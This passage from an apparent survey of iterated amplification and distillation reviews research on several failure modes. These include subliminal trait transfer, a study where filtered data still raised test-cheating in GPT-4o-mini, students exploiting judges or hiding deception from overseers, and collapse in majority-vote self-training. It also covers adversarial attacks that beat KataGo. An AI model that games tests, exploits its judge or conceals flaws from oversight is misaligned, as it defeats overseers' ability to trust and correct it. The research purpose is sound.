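Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step that changes its weights by εΔ, where Δ is the direction and ε the size. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on input x with respect to its weights, so that εJ(x)Δ is roughly how much the step changed those outputs. The student now takes one step towards matching the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. If the loss is the squared error, the direction of the student's step, Δ_S, satisfies

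Δ_S · Δ ≈ 2ε E‖J(x)Δ‖²

where E is the average over the student's training inputs. The right-hand side can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's step made no difference to its outputs on those inputs. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's step made it more likely to mention owls, a small enough step by the student will too.

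If the teacher and student start with different weights, the student's step mostly reflects the difference between the starting models, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers a single small step on unfiltered outputs, while the experiments used many steps on filtered text, so the theorem doesn't predict how strong the effect will be in practice.

A small image classifier showed the same dependence on the starting weights. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits, using a network with 50 spare outputs besides the ten for the digits 0 to 9. They then trained a student only to match the teacher's spare outputs on random noise, yet it could recognise digits with high accuracy if it had the teacher's starting weights. The effect was weaker if the student had instead first learned to imitate the untrained teacher.

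Self-training loops normally meet the condition, because each student comes from the same base model as its teacher. In the owl experiment, the teacher and student had identical weights before training and differed only in their prompts, much as an amplified model differs from the plain model only in its deliberation procedure. Restarting from the original base model, as DeepSeek did in its last round for R1, doesn't avoid the problem, because the teacher came from that base model too.

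If A(n) has a flaw that the overseer hasn't noticed, removing every bad answer from the data may therefore not keep the flaw out of A(n+1). A later section describes what happened to safety-trained models over several rounds of this kind. The mechanism could just as well pass on good behaviour, though these experiments didn't test this. It is unclear which traits can spread this way and whether later training on harmless data removes them. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, only a few animal preferences spread strongly.

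### What does filtering the outputs remove?

Cloud and colleagues tried to remove everything related to the trait, whereas Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, removed only the bad outcomes. Developers might do the same if they could grade answers but not the reasoning behind them.

Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems along with the tests its code had to pass, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to cheat by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case. A prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it did so 28 per cent of the time. The researchers then sampled ten attempts at each problem, chose honest ones and used an automatic judge to filter out any remaining cheating. They also read many of the examples and removed two or three cases that the judge had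 missed, which left 146 examples.

In a form of self-distillation, they trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. The model then cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than before training. When the examples kept their original prompt, the same training made cheating less common.

Filtering removed the dishonest code but left the reasoning that came before it. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent pointed out that a test was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but one test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to get round the mistake, then wrote the correct function. Because the original prompt accounts for such thoughts, a student trained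 without that prompt learns to have them unprompted.

Hidden signals can't be the whole explanation, because the same 146 examples also increased cheating in GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini already cheated often, and training on the examples made them cheat less. But in every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it.

Azarbal and colleagues didn't train a model on the code alone, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from the reasoning. They tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They don't think the mechanism explains why leading models cheat today. In later work, Azarbal reversed the method. The teacher answers with a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and the student learns to give those answers after a more tolerant prompt.

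### Losing the reasoning

Iterated amplification in its original form trains the student only on final answers, which makes mistakes harder to trace. If the student puts korma in a nut-free plan, the overseer has no intermediate replies to check. She could run the teacher on the same request, but that would only show how the teacher reaches its answer, and the student may have arrived at korma another way.

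Developers can also train the student on the teacher's reasoning, as DeepSeek did. The student then writes out steps that people can read, but Azarbal and colleagues' result suggests that it also learns whatever tendencies those steps contain. The steps may not determine its answers, either. The model that Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested usually kept its answer when they put mistakes into its step-by-step reasoning.

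### When the amplified model is a judge

The amplified model can also score the student's answers instead of supplying answers to copy. Hubinger (2020) calls this approval-based amplification in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. People often recognise a good idea more easily than they can come up with one, so a student trained on approval might find solutions that no human would have proposed.

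But the student may also learn to exploit the judge. Suppose the judge overrates transit plans with impressive but irrelevant passenger forecasts, and only one plan in a thousand has them. A student that imitates typical plans will produce one of these about once in a thousand attempts, while a student trained to get the highest score is rewarded for producing one every time. As *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* points out, exploiting the model that gives the feedback is then part of the training objective.

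This risk remains even with good judgement at the top level if applying that judgement throughout training would take too many resources. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* considers a case where a perfect reward signal exists but takes so many resources to use that developers train a less demanding model to predict it. That model will be wrong in some unfamiliar situations, and the system in training may learn to seek them out.

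Training on approval instead of imitation also changes what the loop converges to. Imitation ideally converges to HCH, a tree made up only of people consulting one another. The approval-based tree also contains models at every level, each optimizing for approval from the people and models above it, and Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that such a tree is aligned. One remedy he mentions is to have the human decide on an answer before seeing the model's, then score the model by how close it came. The loop then converges to HCH again, but the human can no longer reward an idea better than their own.

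### Can the amplified model oversee its student?

The main safety argument for distillation is that the teacher is more capable than the student, so it can check the student's work. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares the overseer to a chief executive, who achieves far more with a large team than alone. Christiano thinks researchers have been too pessimistic about reliability, partly because they imagined overseers much less intelligent than the models they check.

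Hubinger notes that an overseer made from the latest model is always at least as strong as the teachers the student learned from. However, the student could become stronger than those teachers by finding a more compact way to do what they do. Even a weaker student might be able to hide something if hiding it is easier than finding it.

The argument works best for answers that the overseer sees. Suppose the amplified model uses twenty calls to check one answer, and the student answers a million requests a day. Checking 1 per cent of them adds 20 per cent to the computation. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, the student gives ten dangerous answers a day, and an overseer that never makes a mistake finds one about every ten days, by which time the student has given about a hundred. Checking every answer would take twenty times as much computation as producing them, which would eliminate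 the savings from distillation.

An overseer that is more capable than the student still can't check an input it never sees, and it may be unable to construct that input itself. For example, it could be much better than the student at mathematics and still be unable to factor RSA-2048. To cover unchecked inputs, the overseer needs a way to find dangerous behaviour before the inputs that trigger that behaviour appear.

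### Hubinger's two proposals

In intermittent oversight, the student trains by imitation as usual, but the amplified model inspects it each time the teacher changes. The amplified model attacks the student with difficult inputs and examines it with transparency tools, which are methods for finding out what a network's internal activity represents. If it finds deception or some other catastrophic tendency, the developers can fix the problem or try another approach.

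The inspections have to be frequent, because a student that became deceptive between two of them might already be hiding it by the next. It may be easier to check for a simpler property that rules out deception. Hubinger suggests myopia, which here means that a model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, without regard to the output's effects.

Relaxed adversarial training makes the inspection part of the training loss. The student learns both to imitate the teacher and to reduce the amplified model's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Training can then steer the student away from deception before it becomes deceptive.

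It is "relaxed" because the adversary, a model that searches for failures, doesn't have to produce an actual input. It only has to describe a kind of input, such as "one that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls this description a pseudo-input. The penalty for a pseudo-input α is roughly

P(α comes up in use) × P(the student behaves unacceptably, given α)

If the overseer puts the first probability at one in a thousand and the second at 20 per cent, the penalty is 0.0002. The overseer has to estimate the second probability by examining how the student works, without seeing any examples. Hubinger thinks this may be possible because the overseer is an amplified version of the student and should know about any trigger the student knows about.

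This relationship also creates what he calls the recursion problem. An overseer built from copies of a flawed model may have the same flaw and fail to report it. He suggests using an older version that the developers still trust as the overseer and, if something goes wrong, searching the saved versions for the point where the problem started. By testing the middle version and halving the range each time, the overseer could locate the change among 1,000 versions in about ten tests. The developers would then retrain from the version just before it. This assumes the overseer can recognise the flaw in a version that has it.

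Relaxed adversarial training rewards the student for passing an overseer's checks, so the student may learn to look safe to that particular overseer. Intermittent oversight puts less pressure on the student to do this, but overseers may discover problems too late. Hubinger proposed both schemes but didn't train a model with either.

### Christiano's techniques for the worst case

Christiano discussed three techniques for improving worst-case reliability in 2018, and Hubinger's proposals draw on them. Christiano was most interested in malign failures, where a system uses its intelligence against people, rather than ordinary mistakes. He thought worst-case reliability might be so difficult that machine learning systems can't be aligned, but he saw no convincing reason to give up.

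Adversarial training uses an adversary to find inputs on which the model fails, then adds them to the training data, but some failures will always remain. If each new failure takes twice as long to find as the last, starting at two seconds, the twentieth takes about twelve days. The thirtieth takes about 34 years, though millions of users could come across it much sooner.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* describes one use of this technique, on a classifier that screens a language model's story continuations for injuries. People used a tool to help them search for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained the classifier on the examples they found. In an online discussion of the project, one participant hoped that future work would find ways to sample errors even when they are extremely rare. Other researchers have tried adversarial training on Go programs,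 and a later section describes the results.

Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that no input leads to bad behaviour. This requires a precise specification of "bad", which nobody has for a general assistant. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification, and carrying the guarantee from one round to the next. DeepMind (2019) described formal verification, along with adversarial testing and robust training, as a way to find and remove bugs in learned models. That is a more limited use than certifying each new student against an amplified overseer.

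Transparency means looking inside the model for signs of how it would fail. Christiano argues that any part of a network capable of intelligent misbehaviour must have become intelligent by doing something useful in training, so that part should be visible during training even if the misbehaviour isn't. Yong and Bach's study of reasoning models, described in the previous section, shows that researchers can sometimes read and change a relevant internal signal, such as how harmful a request seemed. But Yong and Bach already knew what failure they were looking for. Christiano also warns against repeatedly training away whatever the tools reveal, because this could leave only the failures that the tools can't detect.

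A commenter replied that these techniques don't guarantee safety. An adversary would have to find every way a system could fail, since any one of them could cause a catastrophe, and nobody can be sure that a transparency tool shows everything. The commenter still wanted more research on the techniques because each would rule out some failures.

### Using distillation to remove misalignment

Distillation may lose some of a teacher's bad properties as well as its good ones. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes exploiting this by having developers train a weaker model they trust to imitate a powerful one they suspect is misaligned. Ideally, the weaker model would learn the abilities but not the bad aims. Typically, it would be the original base model, and it would learn what the stronger one had gained from reinforcement learning.

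This could work because developers have more choice over the training data the second time. Suppose the only training tasks that made the first model capable also rewarded it for cheating. Once that model is capable, developers can have it work on tasks where it behaves well, and filter out any remaining cheating before training the new model.

Redwood Research sees several ways this could fail. Some bad behaviour, such as quiet sabotage of safety research, may be too subtle to filter out. The new model might also develop an internal structure similar to the old one's, even if its training data contains no bad actions. Cloud and colleagues' results make this second worry more serious, since traits can spread between a model and its own base. They warn that distilling to remove unwanted properties might fail when teacher and student have similar base models. A student from an unrelated base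 would be safer in this respect but would probably cost more to train.

A simple version can backfire. In their first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues removed the cheating from the data, and the student cheated more. Redwood Research's more careful plan is to first choose tasks or adjust the model so that it has little inclination to cheat. Nobody has shown that this would remove a hidden aim from a powerful model.

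A related idea is to use distillation to detect sabotage. As the student learns from sabotaged work, there may be a period when it understands the sabotage but isn't yet misaligned enough to lie about it. Developers could question it then, and could leave the most suspicious examples until late in training to make that period easier to catch. This too is only a proposal. Redwood Research also suggests leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, an idea with experimental support from the paper *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Redwood rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising overall.

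### Would a safe distillation step be competitive?

A distillation step that developers can trust may produce a weaker model. Ofer raised this objection in the discussion of Christiano's AlphaGo Zero essay. If one developer considers only student models that people can verify, and another uses whatever training method works best, the second will probably get the more capable system. Customers or rival governments might then choose that system, even without the guarantee that verification provides.

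If OpenAI could build a generally intelligent agent in X years with no safety restrictions, Ofer gave a 5 per cent chance that building an aligned one by iterated amplification would take at most 2X years, a 30 per cent chance that it would take at most 10X, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take at most 100X. These were personal guesses, and they assumed that distillation used only supervised learning and whatever was needed to make it safe. Ofer still thought amplification might be the most promising approach to alignment, but expected it to need help from governments, possibly including limits on who can buy large amounts of computing power.

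Wei Dai mostly agreed, since anyone who optimises only for efficiency will probably get more of it than someone who must also meet a safety condition. But he noted that Christiano had thought about the details and was more optimistic. In 2017 Christiano had given perhaps as much as a 50 per cent chance that the basic strategy could eventually train state-of-the-art agents.

Christiano is hopeful because the safety condition might be easy to meet. A network may use nearly all of its capacity for a difficult task such as designing a transit system, and need very little to avoid ever deliberately harming the user. Verification might then require only modestly more resources. This depends on limiting the condition to malign failures, because requiring a system never to make a mistake would take far more.

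Redwood Research's cost estimates are also somewhat encouraging. Redwood considers distilling the results of reinforcement learning back into a base model extremely cheap compared with the original training, so developers could repeat the step several times or spend more on checking the student. It is less sure about distilling everything a model learned in its initial training on text. These estimates are also for ordinary distillation, without the guarantees that Ofer expected to be expensive.

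Christiano also argued for starting the research early, so that people would find out in time if the problem was too hard and called for a drastic political response. Wei Dai doubted that the research would give such a clear answer. If a safe method made little progress, people could blame the approach or the researchers, and optimists might keep believing that a competitive version was possible until it was too late to prepare for anything else.

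## Do errors cancel or build up over the rounds?

A student's answers become parts of larger answers in the next round, so a small error rate can grow. The loop stays reliable only if it removes errors about as fast as it adds them. The simplest way to remove them is to ask several copies of the model and take a vote. This works well only if the copies make different mistakes.

### A small model of error growth

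The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose every answer needs two subanswers from the level below and is wrong if either of them is wrong. Each distillation then adds an error of 1 per cent. If e is the error rate at one level, the rate at the next is

e′ = 0.01 + 1 − (1 − e)²

where (1 − e)² is the chance that both subanswers are right. The first level has only the 1 per cent from distillation. The next five have error rates of about 3, 7, 14, 28 and 49 per cent, so by the sixth level the model is wrong about half the time.

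Suppose the overseer puts each subquestion to three copies and takes the majority answer. If each copy errs independently with probability e and there is only one possible wrong answer, the majority is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, the chance that at least two of the three copies err. When e is 1 per cent, this is 0.03 per cent. The error rate then settles near 1.1 per cent, almost all of it from the latest distillation.

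Let c be the share of errors that all three copies have in common, which voting can't remove. The vote then goes wrong with probability

v = ce + (1 − c)(3e² − 2e³)

and the error rate at the next level is 0.01 + 1 − (1 − v)².

| Level | No vote | Vote, independent errors | Vote, c = 0.25 | Vote, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2 | 3% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 4% |
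| 4 | 14% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 6% |
| 5 | 28% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 9% |
| 6 | 49% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 13% |
| Long run | Towards 100% | 1.1% | 2.6% | Towards 100% |

When c is 0.6, voting only slows the growth. Each answer depends on two votes, and each vote lets through the 60 per cent of errors that the copies share, so the next level starts with about 1.2 times as much error as the last. Voting stops the growth only if c is below about 0.3, well under one half, because distillation keeps adding errors and some unshared errors also survive the vote. Even when errors are fully independent, voting can't bring the error rate back down once it has passed about 19 per cent.

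A real loop could do better than this. An overseer may notice that a subanswer makes no sense, and more training can reduce errors at the lower levels, as it did in permutation powering. The model also treats every mistake as equally serious, which matters more for safety than for arithmetic.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano recognised in 2016 that combining many calls to a model would make it less reliable. He proposed a second procedure, reliability amplification, to offset this. He described an unreliable policy as a mixture that behaves well on every input with probability 1 − ε and acts as an adversary with probability ε. The aim is to build a policy of similar ability with a much smaller ε.

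His scheme draws three agents from this mixture. They discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

With ε at 1 per cent, the chance of drawing exactly one adversary is about 3 per cent, and the chance of drawing two or more is only 0.03 per cent. Whether the scheme works therefore depends on how the group handles a single adversary. If the group picked a proposal at random, it would choose that adversary's a third of the time, and its overall failure rate would be 1 per cent, the same as for a single agent. To do better, the two well-behaved agents have to recognise good proposals more often than chance. If they always succeed, the failure rate falls to about 0.03 per cent.

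Voting is simplest when a question has one correct answer that every working copy will give, but many tasks have several good answers. Christiano imagines 99 good answers and one bad one, with each agent choosing at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree on one, the group may have no way to single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1 per cent. Long tasks are harder still, because once the group takes the first step of one agent's plan, it depends on the agent that understands that plan. This could happen if three agents had three different but sensible plans for a transit system. Christiano proposes that the agents develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

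The agents also need similar abilities. Two people can't expect to outvote a malicious superintelligence that is much better at arguing, and even an outvoted adversary could tip the choice between the other two proposals towards one with a subtle flaw. Discussion leaves each agent less time for the task itself, so the group gives up some ability to become more reliable.

For the whole loop to work, capability amplification has to gain more ability for each tenfold increase in errors than reliability amplification loses for each tenfold reduction. Suppose a round of capability amplification adds 3 units of ability and multiplies the error rate by 10, while a round of reliability amplification removes 1 unit and divides the error rate by 10. Doing both adds 2 units and leaves the error rate unchanged. Christiano thought it was plausible but far from certain that this condition would hold.

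Readers of the proposal questioned its assumption about errors. One pointed out that the scheme needs independent results, which three identical agents wouldn't provide. Christiano left it to security amplification to handle questions on which a model nearly always fails.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model have the same weights, so their answers to the same question differ only because the program samples words at random. If the model learned in training that korma contains no nuts, three copies will probably all answer that it is safe for someone with a nut allergy.

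*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) describes this by giving each question its own probability of a correct answer. When a question has only one possible wrong answer, adding copies to a vote helps only if that probability is above 0.5.

Suppose a model is right 99 per cent of the time on 90 questions and 40 per cent of the time on another 10. Its average error rate is 6.9 per cent. If it were equally likely to be wrong on every question, a majority vote among three copies would reduce this to 1.4 per cent. But the vote reduces it only to 6.5 per cent, because most of the errors come from the 10 hard questions, where voting makes errors more likely. With very many copies, the vote gets all 10 wrong and the error rate rises to 10 per cent.

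Real models have the same problem. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small language models, voting among 64 samples gave lower expected accuracy than a single answer on most of the hard science problems. The study also tested two predictors of this that take little compute, agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about each token. Neither worked, so an overseer can't use agreement among the copies to decide which votes to trust.

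### A loop with a faulty overseer

Richard Möhn and William Saunders adapted the code from Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments, and Möhn used it to study an overseer that sometimes fails. Christiano funded and advised the project. Möhn wanted to know when amplification and distillation raise or lower the failure rate, and whether iterated amplification needs a separate procedure for reliability.

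He trained a very small version of the model on easy tasks and made the overseer fail at a set rate. When the overseer didn't fail, the model reached almost perfect accuracy on permutation powering in about 4,000 training steps, which took around 25 minutes on an ordinary computer. In the most encouraging result, the student became more reliable than the amplified model that taught it.

In the original experiments the student had always been less accurate than its teacher. A plausible reason for the difference is that occasional failures have no pattern for the student to learn. If the teacher answers most questions of a kind correctly and gives arbitrary wrong answers to the rest, a small network will learn the rule more easily than it will memorise the exceptions. Distillation would then remove errors, whereas in the small model above it only adds them.

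This is one result from a tiny model, and Möhn wrote that the experiments gave few insights. His other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of mistakes he had made. He planned a version with reinforcement learning but left alignment research in 2020. An overseer that always makes the same mistake would be a harder test, because the student can learn that mistake as a rule.

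### Training on the majority vote

Language models can also learn from majority votes over their own answers. The idea goes back to Huang and colleagues (2022), who had a model answer each question many times and then trained it on its most common answers. Such methods usually ran for only one or a few rounds, but *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a continuing loop.

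Training started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model. At each step, the model generated 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer for that problem, and 0 otherwise. Each step used a new vote, so as the model improved, it could produce better labels for its own training.

Early in training, this worked about as well as reinforcement learning with the correct answers. At its best, it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on three tests not used in training. On two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy matched that of training with correct answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. The peak was about 75 per cent of that model's final accuracy.

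The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had learned to make its solutions agree without solving the problems, by writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. The reward is perfect when all 32 answers agree. Training on a second set of problems caused a similar collapse after more than two passes.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. This is practical in mathematics, but it brings back the external objective the method was designed to avoid.

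Voting can also entrench a mistake on a single question. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer A 40 per cent of the time, the correct answer B 35 per cent of the time and another wrong answer the rest of the time. A wins a large vote, so training makes A more likely and B less likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this kind of reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not it is correct.

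Other models do worse than the one Shafayat and colleagues used. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only models specialised in mathematics improved by training on the majority vote among their own answers. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, improved for a while on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding models for confidence in their own answers led to collapse in every setting.

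Researchers have tried to make the votes harder to exploit. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Co-Rewarding also checks for agreement across related questions and uses a slowly changing teacher, similar to the averaged copy of X in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. TTRL-Guard tries to intervene when correct answers are disappearing from the votes. Both methods reduce the risk of reinforcing a mistake, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

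### How wrong votes can lead to better answers

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that training with voting turns wrong majorities into right ones about three times as often as drawing new samples would explain. This could never happen if voting only reinforced each question's most common answer. The paper's explanation is that all the questions in a batch change the same weights. In the Qwen3 models tested, with batches of 64 to 128, nearly all of the change in the model's output on a question came from the other questions, and less than 0.4 per cent came from the question's own label.

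Wilson and colleagues compared the directions in which training on majority votes and training on correct answers change a model's weights. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. After they corrected for the noise from using different questions, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. In the main model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the correct answer on 82 per cent of them.

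Their formula for the part of the update that points in the wrong direction separates how often the votes are wrong from how far the errors resemble one another:

R² = ε (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

R is the size of this misdirected part relative to the correct update, B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share of those questions whose majority answer is wrong. The terms s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of one question's error and correct contribution, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how much the errors and the correct contributions each point the same way across questions.

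Suppose a fifth of the votes are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured in their main model. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), R is 0.18 for a batch of 256 questions and 0.06 for a batch ten times as large. If ρ_e is 0.045, R is 0.33 for the smaller batch and still 0.30 for the larger one. A larger batch averages out unrelated errors but leaves nearly all of the shared direction.

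Random errors do little harm even when they are common. If a program reverses each 0-or-1 reward r with probability ε, the expected reward becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)r. Reinforcement learning compares each reward with the average for that question, so the constant ε drops out and the update shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε without changing direction. Wilson and colleagues reversed up to 30 per cent of the correct rewards at random, and the direction stayed the same. When they reversed the same share by a fixed rule, picking the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

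Christiano had made a similar point about training by reward. An overseer that fails 1 per cent of the time changes the average reward by only about 0.01, so the system should still learn to avoid actions that are very bad. This too depends on the overseer not favouring the same bad action every time it fails.

When a wrong answer wins a vote, most or many of the copies have made the same mistake on that question, so the results do not mean that copies of a model make independent mistakes. Wilson and colleagues found that these shared mistakes were unrelated from one question to the next. In the dinner example, a mistake about korma might disappear as the model learns about other dishes, unless it thinks cream sauces in general are free of nuts. But if the overseer uses the korma answer in a plan before then, the plan is still dangerous.

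The similarity in direction also doesn't guarantee the same result after many steps. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, training on correct answers still produced the better final model, as measured by its majority answers on new problems. They expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, or when training repeats the same questions until errors build up. The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw after repeated passes through one training set fits the second prediction, but doesn't prove that accumulated errors caused it.

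### Model collapse

Voting at least selects among a model's answers. When developers instead train each new model on unselected samples from the last, quality can decline even without a reward to exploit. This decline is called model collapse, and the best-known paper on it is by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it typically appears within a few generations if each model is trained on too little fresh real data.

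Rare material is easy to lose. Suppose one in a thousand of the current model's dinner plans includes a certain regional dish, and a developer trains the next model on a sample of 1,000 plans. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them includes the dish. The next model may then never suggest it, and no later round would bring it back unless the developer added new data.

Errors in common material can accumulate too. For example, a model might estimate just one number, the average cost of a family's weekly food. It estimates the average from n real bills, generates n new bills around that estimate, and passes them to the next model, which does the same. Each round adds another sampling error. If the new bills replace the old, the variance of the estimate after G rounds is G times what it was after the first.

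Keeping all the earlier bills changes this. In round 2 the new bills are half of the data, so their sampling error has only half its usual effect on the average, and in round 3 it has a third. Variance depends on the square of the error, so the total relative to the first round is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, the number in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024). The developer doesn't need to know which bills are real, as long as the originals stay in the collection.

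*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested the same comparison on generative models of several sizes and designs. The models tended to collapse when each generation's output replaced the original data, but avoided collapse when the output was added to it. Much of the earlier research had assumed replacement, but accumulation is more realistic because developers have little reason to throw away their original data.

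Other researchers still consider mixed data harmful. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that much of the dispute comes from different meanings of "collapse". Accumulation prevents collapse in the sense of error that grows without limit, even though real data become an ever smaller share of the total. It may not prevent collapse in the sense of any lasting loss compared with training on real data alone.

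By 2026 both sides could agree that repeatedly replacing real data with unselected model samples makes models worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* recommends accumulating real data or keeping the share of real data high, but also warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. The amount of real data a developer needs therefore depends on whether they want to avoid steady decline or keep improving as fast as real data would allow.

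The review's claim that training only on synthetic data makes collapse inevitable is too broad for the loops discussed here. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games, and the program in Christiano and colleagues' toy tasks discarded old examples. Neither loop collapsed, because game results and H's lookups kept adding reliable information that a plain sample from the model lacks.

Keeping old data also does little to fix a systematic mistake. If the original recipes list korma without its nuts, keeping those recipes preserves the error, and a student's later plans will repeat it. Harm can also build up when the data contains no visible mistakes, as with the drift in refusals described in a later section.

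## How robust are Go programs trained by expert iteration?

AlphaGo Zero's wins show how well it plays on average. Worst-case reliability is harder to establish, because someone has to look for the positions where a program fails. Researchers have done this with KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019. KataGo learns by the same cycle of search, self-play and retraining as AlphaGo Zero, with changes that let it train with much less compute.

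*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) explains why Go should be a favourable test. The best programs play far better than any human, and an attacker can only choose among the legal moves. Playing well and playing safely don't conflict in principle, because a move that defeats an attack is also a good move, whereas an assistant that refuses more requests may become safer but less useful. The rules also give training a correct result for every finished game. Self-play supplies an opponent that is trying to win, and idealised versions of it provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

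### Training an attacker against a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo:

1. The attacker starts with random weights and plays against a copy of KataGo whose weights never change.
2. When the attacker searches, it uses its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
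3. It learns only from its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo.
4. Once it wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo, and eventually versions that search more.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The attacker's main advantage was that KataGo could not learn from losing.

The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules, then passed as well, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. They then trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness.

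### The cyclic attack

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker first builds a small group in an area that KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join up into a ring, and the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it often doesn't detect the threat until one move before it loses the ring. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent.

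The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits (MCTS simulations) per move, enough to play well beyond human level, the attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games. That figure comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

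Amateurs easily beat the attacker, but it had learned to exploit one weakness in KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, even though it still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Those rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it should hardly ever beat a superhuman program. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the researchers' own summary, reports that Tencent's Fine Art is also vulnerable.

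Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move.

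Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, so ordinary games had done little to reveal them.

### Can training on the attack remove it?

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against a version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the new versions, and it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, with a slightly different form of the cyclic attack.

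Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo, after the developers had added more positions and raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a per cent. They report that further training raised an attacker's win rate from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence, but they don't say how much search KataGo used in those games. In their detailed results, the attacker won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 version at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

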